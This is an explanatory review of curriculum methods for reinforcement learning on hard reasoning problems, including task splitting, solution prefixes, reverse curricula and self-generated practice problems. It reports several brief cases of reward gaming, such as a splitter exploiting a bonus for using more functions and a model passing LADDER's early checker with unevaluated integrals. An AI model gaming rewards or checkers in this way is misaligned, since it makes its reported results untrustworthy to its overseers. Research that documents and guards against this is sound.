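Most of A2D's gain over GRPO came from removing the sub-questions from the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 30.4% on four benchmarks with GRPO, 31.0% with A2D when the sub-questions stayed in the training prompt, and 35.4% when they were removed. In another run, a model that had the sub-questions in both its training and test prompts was ahead of A2D for the first 100 updates but then fell behind, which Chen and colleagues attribute to growing dependence on the sub-questions.

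SCRL's mixed training seems to transfer better. Even when Jiang and colleagues counted only attempts at the undivided problems, SCRL solved more training problems at least once than GRPO did. On three hard benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and IMO-Bench), SCRL's pass@1 was 13.5%, compared with 9.8% for GRPO.

SCRL's benefit is less clear with 64 attempts. Its average pass@64 on those benchmarks was 41.4%, compared with 36.8% for GRPO, but the base model had already reached 40.5%. Most of SCRL's lead over GRPO therefore came from GRPO falling below the base model. Imitating DeepSeek's worked solutions gave a higher pass@64 than SCRL, at 48.6%, but a lower pass@1, at 9.2%.

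In MagicBeanStalk, Lu and colleagues ran a more direct test on about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times. With another eight attempts at each problem, the model solved 9.5% of them at least once before training and 25.0% after training on the new problems. Training on problems that teachers wrote directly from the hard ones raised the share to 23.2%. The learning clearly carried over to the hard problems, but splitting accounted for little of the improvement on them.

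### What happens when the split is wrong

If the first question in SCRL is ambiguous or has the wrong reference answer, a rollout can lose credit for all its later answers. The method can even discourage later answers that are correct, as it did with rollout D in the example. A longer series creates more chances for this, which is one reason Jiang and colleagues stopped at four questions.

Reference answers can be wrong even when they come from a strong teacher model. Three other models checked the answers to 150 of MagicBeanStalk's mathematics problems. They unanimously rejected 8% of the answers, and a majority confirmed only 80%. Some rejected answers may be right, because the judges can also fail on hard problems. But training against a wrong reference answer would penalize correct work.

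A splitter can also learn goals that work only on its training problems. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) studies tasks in which a model must infer a program from examples of inputs and outputs. One version of the splitter received no supervision on its intermediate goals, and the accuracy of those goals fell to 2–9%, compared with 75–80% under supervision. The solver still recovered more than half of the required program parts on the training tasks, but the system solved fewer than 20% of new tasks in a single evaluation run.

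DecompRL's splitter learned a different shortcut during training. It planned fewer and fewer functions, which reduced the risk that separately written parts wouldn't fit together. With only one function, the method would become ordinary program writing. Decugis and colleagues slowed this decline by giving more weight to the best combinations and by training the splitter and the function writer in turn. They also tried a simple bonus for using more functions, but the model learned to exploit it.

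## Starting partway through a known solution

SCRL rewrites a worked solution into separate questions, so its success depends on how well the questions are chosen. A simpler method gives the model the first part of the unchanged solution, called a prefix. The model gets the usual reward if it finishes the problem correctly. In a reverse curriculum, training starts with prefixes that leave out only the last step. The prefixes get shorter as the model succeeds, until the model starts with only the problem.

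### Why working backward shortens the search

In the earlier example of six steps with ten options each, learning one step at a time cut the search from about a million attempts to about 60. A reverse curriculum achieves the same reduction by starting with the last step. Given the first five steps, the model only has to guess the sixth, which takes about ten attempts. Once it has learned that step, it starts one step earlier and again has only one new step to learn.

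In a reverse curriculum, every attempt works toward the original final answer, so the ordinary outcome reward is enough. A curriculum that starts with only the first step and adds later ones also needs a way to check each shorter version of the problem.

The argument depends on the model having already learned the later steps. The table covers the last stage, when the model must guess the first step and then complete the other five.

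| Accuracy on each of the five later steps | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 90% | 17 |
| 50% | 320 |
| 10% (untrained) | 1,000,000 |

Real solutions also don't divide into equally hard steps. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, measured how often a model solved five hard mathematics problems when given solution prefixes of different lengths. The success rate stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumped. On such a problem, the model must eventually find the key idea itself. Knowing how to finish the solution helps it recognise that the idea is useful, but doesn't make it more likely to come up with the idea by chance.

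### From robots and games to language models

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to slide a ring onto a peg and to turn a key in a lock. They started with the task already complete, used random movements to find nearby starting positions, and kept those from which the arm succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. Ordinary training from all positions succeeded only about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, almost entirely from positions close to the goal, while the reverse curriculum also worked from positions far away.

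This method needs no demonstration, but it does need a simulator that can place the arm in any position, and random movements must lead gradually away from the goal. Random changes to a finished proof rarely produce a sensible half-finished one, so language models need a written solution.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used one recorded playthrough to train an agent on an Atari game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They started the agent partway through the recording and moved the starting point earlier whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the recording's score from that point. The agent eventually scored 74,500 from the beginning of the game, compared with 71,500 in the recording. Its average fell to 10,000 when the game randomly repeated some of its moves, so part of what it had learned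 was one specific route. The method also worked much less well on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

The paper states that learning time grows with the square of the number of steps, while OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration*, a blog post on the same work, describes the growth as linear. Both are right for the six-step example, depending on whether one counts attempts or individual steps. The number of attempts grows linearly, to 60, but attempts get longer as the starting point moves back, so the number of individual steps grows with the square, to 210. Robotics researchers still use reverse curricula. *FlashRFCL* (2026) describes one followed by a second stage in which the robot practises from a wider range of starting positions.

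The first main use with language models was R3, which Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) presented in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. They cut each worked solution at five or six points and trained Llama2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on eight tasks in mathematics, logic and reading. R3 averaged 65.6%, which is 4.1 points above ordinary reinforcement learning. (The eight published scores actually average 65.9%.)

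R3 mixes all the starting points throughout training, so it is not a strict reverse curriculum. When Xi and colleagues instead moved the starting point back in stages, average accuracy was 62.8%, only 1.3 points above the baseline, and it dropped at each stage change. Most of R3's gain therefore came from having several starting points rather than from their order. The baseline already solved 45% of GSM8K problems, so this model did not face a zero-reward barrier.

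### When the order does matter

Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, tested a task that is much harder to solve by guessing. The model reads 16 bits and writes 16 pairs of bits. The first bit of each pair can be either 0 or 1. The second must show whether the first bit, the matching input bit and the previous pair's second bit add up to an odd or even number. A model that guesses gets the whole sequence right once in 65,536 attempts, but if it sees the first 15 pairs, it gets the last one right half the time.

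AdaBack adjusts the length of the revealed prefix separately for each problem. Suppose it reveals 60% of a solution. If the model's average reward reaches a set threshold, the next prefix for that problem is a random length between 0% and 60%. Otherwise, the next prefix is longer than 60%. Using AdaBack with 1,024 training examples, a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned the task in under 700 updates. Training the model to imitate the solutions and then using ordinary reinforcement learning taught it only the format. R3 reached a reward of 0.8, but only after more than 16,000 updates.

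On mathematics, the two methods were much closer. R3 was slightly better on GSM8K, where solutions are short and easy to cut into steps. AdaBack was better on a harder collection, scoring 9.0% to R3's 6.6% with the smaller model. AdaBack gave no benefit to models that quickly solved nearly all their training problems without help. This fits the theory that Amani and colleagues cite, in which ordering helps most when easy examples are rare. They also cite Havrilla and colleagues (2024), who moved starting points backward on reasoning tasks and saw negligible gains.

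### Keeping success near 50%

Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, adjusts prefixes to keep the success rate near 50%, where GRPO's groups are most informative. His method first tries several prefix lengths on a sample of 512 problems to find a suitable starting length. Every ten updates, it then measures success across all recent rollouts and changes the share of each solution that it reveals:

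new share = current share + (50% − current success) × (last change in share / last change in success)

Suppose success was 62% with 64% of the solution revealed, and 58% with 60% revealed. Each extra percentage point of prefix then seems to raise success by one point, so the formula gives a new share of 52%, but the method limits each change to 5 points, so it reveals 55% instead. As the model improves, it succeeds more often with the same prefix, and the method shortens the prefix again.

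All problems share this basic setting because each one appears only two or three times in a run, too rarely to tune a separate setting for it. Harder problems get up to 15 percentage points more of the solution, and easier ones up to 15 points less. Over the last fifth of training, an upper limit on the length of every prefix falls to zero.

Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems and tested it without prefixes on 1,000 new problems of the same difficulty. All training methods in the table used the same amount of compute, not counting the compute for the initial measurements.

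| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.8% |
| GRPO | 30.1% |
| Prefix lengths fixed for each problem | 36.2% |
| One shrinking prefix share for all problems | 36.8% |
| Prefixes adjusted toward 50% success | 48.2% |

Prefixes also save compute because the model writes only the rest of each solution. The adjusted run made about two passes through the data while GRPO made one. GRPO remained far behind when it got as many updates, so the extra passes don't explain the result.

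Adjusting the prefixes mattered more than the exact target. Targets between 37.5% and 62.5% gave similar results, and even a 12.5% target led to a result of 41.9%, well above those from fixed prefixes. These comparisons mostly rest on single runs, and Beliaev has not released the code.

As he acknowledges, a model that succeeds 50% of the time may also learn less from finishing the last few lines than from solving the whole problem. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) gives a related formula, in which the benefit of a prefix depends on the chance that the model can replace the rest of the solution with its own correct text, multiplied by how improbable the text it replaces is for that model. A nearly complete prefix makes success likely but leaves almost nothing to replace, so the prefix with the highest success rate may not be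 the best.

### Mixing attempts with and without a prefix

Qu and colleagues use a simpler rule in their method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE). Before training, they try a few prefix lengths for each problem and keep the shortest one that leads the base model to at least one success. If none does, they use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. The prefix goes into the prompt with an instruction to build on it, and its length stays fixed during training. Half of the hard training prompts include a prefix.

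The table shows results for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on its 256 hard training problems and on HMMT 2025, a mathematics contest it hadn't trained on. No test prompt included a prefix.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, with POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
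| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, with POPE | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

POPE helped most when easy problems would otherwise have crowded out the hard ones. Its gain over training on hard problems alone was smaller at pass@1 than at pass@16, so it mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve at least occasionally. Qu and colleagues argue that reasoning models don't need changing prefix lengths, because they revisit earlier steps and so practise them anyway. In Beliaev's results, however, most of the gain came from adjusting the prefix length. The two studies used different models and training mixtures, and Beliaev didn't test POPE, so the disagreement is unresolved.

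### Does the skill carry over to attempts without a prefix?

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Setlur and colleagues trained only on problems with prefixes. Success improved first near the prefix lengths used in training, then with shorter prefixes, and finally with none. They call this back-generalization. When every training prefix was very long, the transfer was much slower but still measurable after 800 updates.

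Qu and colleagues think transfer depends on the model reworking the prefix in its own words. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or mentioning any of the prefix. It then solved more problems with prefixes but did worse without them, so training can make a model dependent on prefixes.

Setlur and colleagues doubt that going over the prefix again is the whole explanation. On one problem, the model at first mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem in nearly 90% of its attempts with a prefix, because many of the prefixes referred to it. That approach became rarer during training, and one based on a theorem of Dirichlet, initially found in under 2% of attempts, became more common. The same shift appeared in attempts without a prefix. So the model didn't simply copy the approach it was shown, although this evidence comes from tracking keywords on two problems.

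In Beliaev's experiment, the model still reached 44.8% without prefixes when he left out the forced withdrawal at the end, compared with 48.2% with it. He also reports that the final model solved, in one attempt without help, about 17% of the problems that the base model had failed 16 times. This is weaker evidence of new ability than it appears, because 16 failures don't rule out occasional success and he gives no matching figure for GRPO.

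*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a way to measure dependence. For each correct answer written with a hint, the method compares the probability of that text with and without the hint. If R is the average logarithm of this ratio, then

success without the hint ≥ success with the hint × e^(−R)

If the model succeeds on 50% of attempts with the hint and R = 2, it must succeed on at least 6.8% without it. The guarantee weakens quickly for long answers. If the hint makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, R is about 10 and the guaranteed rate is only 0.002%. The true rate can be much higher, since the hint may have made other correct answers less likely.

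Gradually withdrawing hints during training seems to reduce models' dependence on them. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026), models averaged 62.6 when the hints were gradually removed and 60.8 when they stayed. The paper presents this as evidence that models don't come to rely on hints, but some reliance would explain why models trained with permanent hints scored lower.

Other methods limit help from the start. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds hints only when a test group of attempts all get the same reward. *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) gives expert prefixes when the model's rewards are too low. Most attempts remained unguided throughout training.

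### Where the solutions come from

Every method that starts partway through a solution needs at least part of one that leads to the right answer. Setlur and colleagues obtained theirs by taking 1,000 problems that a Llama model had failed 512 times and sampling until it solved each one. This search takes a lot of compute, but it happens only once, and training can reuse each solution many times. Even counting the search, their method needed about half as much compute as the best alternative to reach the same training reward. The search still depends on the model eventually succeeding, so it can't supply a first solution to a problem beyond the model's ability.

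*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) also takes prefixes from the model's own attempts. If one or two of eight attempts succeed, it restarts from partway through a success, and if six or seven succeed, it restarts from partway through a failure. Both kinds of restart move the success rate toward 50%. But the method discards groups in which every attempt fails, where help is most needed.

Solutions written by people or other models may contain text that the trained model would almost never produce, and training it to imitate such text can harm its performance. When Qu and colleagues trained their model to copy full human solutions, its pass@1 on the hard problems was only 2.0%, and its HMMT score fell below the base model's. Prefix methods avoid this imitation by updating the model only on what it writes after the prefix.

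An unfamiliar prefix can still be hard to continue. In about 6% of Beliaev's measurements, revealing more of the solution lowered the success rate, mostly with long prefixes in an unfamiliar style. But the overall effect seems small. Setlur's Llama model did about as well with prefixes from a Qwen model as with its own. In Beliaev's experiment, reference solutions from DeepSeek-R1 gave 48.2% and solutions found by repeated sampling gave 46.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

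These results concern models that could follow the solutions they were given. Qu and colleagues expect that prefixes won't be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires, and suggest that the model may then have to learn directly from the solution text.

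## Models that write their own easier problems

Prefix methods need a known solution, and the curricula in earlier sections need someone to supply the easier problems. The model may be able to write them. A student who can't integrate a complicated fraction can still write down a simpler one, and a language model has been trained on enough textbooks to do the same. But an invented problem has no answer key, and it may be harder than the original or useless as practice.

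### Simpler versions of an integral

*LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) uses integration, a task that needs no answer key. Integrating a function is often hard, but checking the result is easy because a computer can measure the area under the curve numerically. For example, if a model answers that the integral of 2x is x², the area under 2x between 3 and 3.1 should be 3.1² − 3², or 0.61, which matches the measured area. The checker compares the two values on five short, randomly placed intervals and accepts the answer if they agree to within 1% on all of them.

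The model first lists changes that affect how hard an integral is, such as lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator. For each training integral, the method picks three to five of these changes and has the model write ten variants at a time. The model then writes simpler variants of each variant, up to three levels deep. When Simonds and Yoshiyama only asked for easier versions, the model kept repeating itself, so they also varied the sampling temperature and told it to think like Euler or Gauss. GRPO then trains the model on the variants.

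The model often misjudges difficulty, and the variants that turn out too hard mostly waste compute. In the paper's example, the original problem is to integrate (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1), and the first "simpler" variant is x²/(x⁴ + 1). The original denominator equals (x² + 1)², so the fraction reduces to 1/(x² + 1), a standard textbook integral. The variant is much harder, and its answer contains logarithms and inverse tangents. In the experiments with a small Llama model, about 8% of the variants took a symbolic algebra program more than five seconds, and many others were harder than the problems they were derived from.

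The small model was Llama 3.2 3B. Simonds and Yoshiyama collected 110 university-level integrals that GPT-4o, a much larger model, could solve and the Llama model couldn't. They used ten for training and 100 for testing.

| Training | Test integrals solved |
|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 1% |
| None, ten attempts | 2% |
| The ten original integrals | At most 3%, then 0% |
| About 5,000 variants of those ten | 82% |

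Training on the original problems collapsed within 30 updates. The model also earned a reward for putting its answer in the right format, which may have reinforced well-formatted wrong answers.

The comparison changes two things, because the variants were both easier and 500 times as numerous. Training on 5,000 integrals as hard as the originals would show how much of the gain came from using easier problems. Overlap with the test set is a smaller concern. Five variants exactly matched test integrals, and leaving those out would lower the score to 81% at worst, though checking for exact matches misses variants that differ from a test integral only in a coefficient.

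The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on 9,000 variants of questions from past qualifying exams for the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. On the 20 questions of the 2025 exam, its average score over three runs rose from 50% to 73%. GPT-4o scored 42% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 80%. Training this model involved no zero-reward barrier, and the researchers report no training run on the past questions themselves, so the result is weaker evidence of the value of variants than the Llama experiment is.

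### Practising for a single question

Simonds and Yoshiyama also applied the method to individual exam questions that the trained model still got wrong. For each question, the model wrote about 800 variants and trained on them for 100 updates. They restored the original weights before moving to the next question. They call this test-time reinforcement learning, because the training happens after the test question is known.

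The extra training solved three or four more questions and raised the score to 90%. But a question counted as solved if the model produced a right answer at any point during its 100 updates, so this score isn't comparable with o1's 80%, which came from single attempts without a checker. The extra training also beat 100 attempts per question by the first-stage model, which is a fairer comparison.

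When the researchers applied the same procedure to the original Qwen model, it solved none of these questions. The model had evidently learned something about integrals in general during the first stage that it couldn't learn from 800 variants of one question.

### Rewarding a teacher for a student's progress

Most mathematics problems have no checker like LADDER's, because the only way to know whether a number is the right answer is to solve the problem. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, therefore let the model invent the answers along with the questions, and judged the questions by whether practice on them helped. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a teacher and a student, and a set of hard problems with known answers. The teacher never sees the hard problems. The loop runs as follows:

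1. The teacher writes 256 questions with answers, which the software divides into four sets of 64.
2. For each set, four separate copies of the student train on it for ten updates.
3. Each trained copy attempts 64 of the hard problems. The set's reward is the average gain in accuracy over the untrained student.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the teacher, using the difference between each set's reward and the average of the other three.
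5. The software discards the trained students. But if the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds one percentage point, one of the students trained on the best set becomes the new starting point, and the method saves that set.

Suppose the four sets raise accuracy by 3, 1, 0 and 0 points. Their advantages are about +2.7, 0, −1.3 and −1.3. Every question in a set gets the same advantage, so it takes many rounds to distinguish the kinds of question that help. The signal is also small. One percentage point is less than one extra problem solved out of 64, so the method averages over four students per set.

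A problem counted as hard if the base model failed it in all 128 attempts. This left 719 problems from MATH, 1,428 from HARP and 316 from OlympiadBench, all of which are collections of competition problems. Half of each group was used for training and half for testing. The base model still solved 7.5% of the MATH test problems within 32 fresh attempts, so these problems weren't completely out of reach.

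The table gives the results on the test halves. Apart from the base model, every row includes training on the hard problems.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@32 | HARP, pass@32 | OlympiadBench, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.3% | 7.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Hard problems only | 0.5% | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| With questions from a teacher rewarded for difficulty | 1.0% | 14.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
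| With SOAR's saved questions | 1.7% | 18.9% | 12.3% | 12.0% |
| With 128 ordinary MATH problems | 2.1% | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |

SOAR roughly doubled pass@32 on MATH compared with training on the hard problems alone. The students trained on groups of 32 attempts per problem, so pass@32 is also the share of problems on which a group would contain a success. The questions in the OlympiadBench column came from a SOAR run on HARP, so they also helped with problems that hadn't been used to develop them.

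Most of the improvement at 32 attempts came from the invented questions. A student trained only on these questions, at most 256 of them, reached 18.1% on MATH. Adding the hard problems mainly improved pass@1, from 1.0% to 1.7%. The teacher learned to write useful questions without getting better at solving the hard problems, which suggests that the two abilities are largely separate.

The gains are small in absolute terms, and results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points around the 18.9%. Training on ordinary MATH problems gave better results on two of the three test sets and about the same on the third, so SOAR is mainly of interest where no such problems exist.

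SOAR also needs a lot of compute. One run took 32 processors 48 to 60 hours, or 16 to 20 times the compute of training one student afterwards. To test whether compute alone explains the gain, Sundaram and colleagues trained on the hard problems with 128 rollouts per problem instead of 32, which gave 12.4% on MATH. That run used only about four times the usual compute, so training on the hard problems with as much compute as SOAR might still do better.

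### Do the invented problems need right answers?

Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the saved questions. It rated about 65% as complete and solvable, but only 33% as having a correct answer. The teacher rewarded for difficulty wrote correct answers 55% of the time, but its questions helped less. The researchers conclude that clear and varied questions matter more than correct answers.

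Wrong answers can help even though they reward the student for making mistakes. In a quarter of the saved questions, the reasoning was sound and only the final calculation was wrong, so a student that matches such an answer may have used the right method. The student also earned a small reward for any answer in the required format, but this can't explain the gain because training on the hard problems alone offered the same reward.

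The evidence shows that a training set with many wrong answers can be useful, but the errors may still do harm. The two teachers' questions differed in variety as well as correctness. Training new students on SOAR's sets with the answers corrected would separate the effects of these two differences.

The other teacher probably did worse because its questions lacked variety. It earned 1 − s for each question, where s was the share of the student's 32 attempts that matched the teacher's answer, or nothing if s was 0. The reward was therefore highest for questions that the student got right once in 32 attempts, which are much harder than the 50% success rate that some curricula aim for. The reward climbed steadily during training while the questions became more alike. On a measure of how many distinct ideas a set of questions contains, the untrained teacher scored 34.9, the SOAR teachers 32.0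 and 34.7, and the teacher rewarded for difficulty 10.8. One of the three teachers rewarded for difficulty produced questions that led to little or no progress on any of the three collections.

### AlphaProof and the variants of one theorem

Formal mathematics makes it possible to check solutions to a much wider range of invented problems. When a proof is written in Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code, a program can verify every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. According to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof uses a network with three billion parameters to propose proof steps and estimate how promising a partial proof is.

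DeepMind announced AlphaProof in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. A language model translated about a million problems into Lean, often writing several versions of the same problem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the size of the resulting collection as about 80 million formal problems. AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove them, and each verified proof reinforced the model.

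For the hardest problems, the system continues training after it receives the target, generating many variants and training only on these and the target for up to several days. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave examples of variants in an interview, according to a post by Rute (2024) on a forum for Lean users. If a theorem concerns all numbers, the system might first try to prove it for even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some limit. A proof of a special case can contain an idea that the general proof also needs.

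At the 2024 Olympiad, Google DeepMind's staff translated the six problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The four solutions earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, and 21 of those points came from AlphaProof. DeepMind reports that the systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for the others, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. DeepMind credits training on variants during the contest, but its announcement doesn't show how far the system would have got by searching for three days without them.

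AlphaProof used far more compute than LADDER or SOAR. *NanoProof* (2026), which presents a smaller prover, gives AlphaProof's reported compute as 80,000 TPU-days for the main reinforcement learning and 500 TPU-days for each problem that gets its own training. (A TPU is Google's chip for machine learning.) Finishing 500 TPU-days in three days takes about 167 chips. Training separately on each problem in a 244-problem benchmark would take 122,000 TPU-days, more than the main training. ABEL, another prover, needed 96 days on a single graphics processor for its whole training.

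### Later work on training for a single problem

Some later systems also train on a single target problem but don't need easier variants of it. *ThetaEvolve* works on open optimization problems such as packing circles into a given space, where every valid attempt gets a numerical score. Using an open model with eight billion parameters, it improved the best known bounds on two such problems. Across two models and four problems, it did better with reinforcement learning than with search alone. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) improved on ThetaEvolve with the same model and compute, and set new records on nearly every problem it tried, in mathematics, biology and two areas of programming. A slightly better packing earns a slightly higher score, so these methods can learn long before they reach a record. Easier variants are most useful for proving theorems, where a proof is either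 complete or not and so earns no partial score.

Formal proof has also become cheaper. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), an AI agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. By comparison, 500 TPU-days (12,000 chip-hours) would cost $12,000 even at a dollar per chip-hour. A basic agent that alternated between writing proofs with a language model and checking them in Lean solved the same nine problems, but cost more on the hardest ones. With a strong enough model, trial and error against a checker can apparently replace some of AlphaProof's training on variants.

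### How invented problems go wrong

A checker for invented problems must be hard to exploit, because the model is trained to satisfy it. Early versions of LADDER's checker accepted an unevaluated integral as a solution, since it has the right numerical value. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters against such answers. Lean is much less likely to accept an invalid proof, and AlphaProof, which uses Lean, can also learn from false variants because it earns credit for disproving them. But Lean doesn't check whether a statement is worth proving. A theorem about all natural numbers below zero is true only because no such numbers exist, and a model can prove it in one line.

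SOAR checks only the format of individual questions, so it depends entirely on the hard problems and their known answers. This makes it unsuitable for a single unsolved problem, which LADDER and AlphaProof can both handle.

Keeping the problems related to the target can conflict with keeping them varied. When Sundaram and colleagues showed their teacher sample questions, it often copied them, so they left the samples out and relied on the reward. LADDER and AlphaProof derive every variant from a target, which keeps the variants close to it at first, but the connection weakens with each step. On the Integration Bee questions, third-level variants were so simple that they had little to do with the originals, so the researchers stopped at two levels. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) gives the problem writer a specific target each time and trains it to write problems relevant to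 that target.

Models also tend to write problems that are too easy. Lu and colleagues used strong teacher models to build new problems out of simpler ones. They found that the teachers drifted toward easy paraphrases unless the method rejected problems that the weakest student solved too often. The self-guidance method instead trains its solver only on problems that the solver gets right at most half the time, so trivial problems don't affect the solver.

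Filters of this kind measure difficulty, but a problem of suitable difficulty can still teach the wrong habit. For example, the model that practised on two-branch star graphs learned to stop after two branches, and all of those practice answers would have passed LADDER's checker. SOAR's reward could detect the mistake because it measures progress on the target problems, but each update of the teacher requires training 16 students. *CompassPlay* (2026), which compares SOAR with a different way of rewarding the problem writer, had to rebuild SOAR from its paper because no public code existed. It ran SOAR only once, for 20 rounds instead of 200, and with five changes to the original method.

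## What the base model must already be able to do

Splitting a task helps only if the model can sometimes solve the pieces. In LADDER, practising on easier variants of a single exam integral failed completely without earlier training on other integrals. How much splitting can help depends on what the model can do before reinforcement learning starts, and researchers disagree about how much the training can add to those abilities.

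### The case that training only makes existing solutions more likely

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning many attempts at the same problems. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and other models on programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for the 32-billion-parameter base model than for its trained version.

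For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Similarly, in one of the study's runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell during training.

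Base models can reach their rare correct answers through sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that the base model rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

They also looked for solutions that only the trained model could write. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. They also measured perplexity, which is how improbable the tokens of a text are on average. The base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own more typical answers. But the perplexity check covered only two problems, and it can't rule out a new idea, because a single step that the base model would take once in a million attempts raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only about 1.4%.

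Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher. Distillation, here training a small model on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, lifted pass@k well above the base model's at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that demonstrations can bring in new ways of reasoning and that current reinforcement learning doesn't. They leave open whether much longer training or better exploration would change this. They also tested only standard training recipes, so their results provide little evidence about curricula designed to get around the zero-reward barrier.

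### The case that it can teach new combinations

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a task that pre-training can't have covered. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated neighboring letters and another reverses the string, so together they turn "book" into "bok" and then "kob".

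Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately. It solved problems with the function's definition in the prompt, then trained on its correct solutions with the definition removed. In the second stage, the prompts gave only the functions' names, and the model trained on single functions or on pairs. The test used functions left out of the second stage.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
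|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on chains of four functions from 1% to 15%. On three-function problems, the models in the other two rows mostly ignored part of the chain or misread its structure. After reinforcement learning on pairs, however, the model no longer skipped functions, and most of its remaining errors were within a single function.

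What the model learned from reinforcement learning on strings carried over even to Countdown, which was not part of that training. A model that had learned Countdown's basic skills from supervised training solved about 17% of three-number puzzles before the reinforcement learning and 35% after it. A model without those basic skills failed completely.

Yuan and colleagues argue, in response to Yue's group, that benchmarks of mixed difficulty hide new skills. On one- and two-function problems, their base model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts increased, consistent with Yue's results. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024.

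A growing lead doesn't settle the dispute, since it would also appear if training had only made very rare solutions less rare. The same doubt applies to the h1 model's lead at 128 attempts and to the problems that E2H Reasoner's base models failed to solve in 256 attempts. Both sides use a practical number of attempts to judge whether a solution was out of the base model's reach.

For splitting, the source of the first rewards matters more. Yuan's base model could already solve many pairs given enough attempts. Reinforcement learning amplified those successes, which is consistent with Yue's account, and what the model learned from them then worked on longer chains. So in the same run, Yue's account can be right at the level the model trained on, and Yuan's can be right a level or two above it.

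### How large the first step can be

Training a model on separate skills rarely teaches it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on them above 69%, yet the models mostly failed on problems that required two of them together. Transfer works better in the other direction. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills. A curriculum that splits a task into isolated skills may therefore leave out the hard part, which is learning to combine them.

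The first combinations must also be easy enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models were trained by reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts. They improved substantially if their earlier supervised training had included two-part problems, but did not improve if it had covered only the separate skills. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan's result. One likely reason is that Yuan's model started reinforcement learning on pairs, while these models had to go from single skills to problems with at least three parts.

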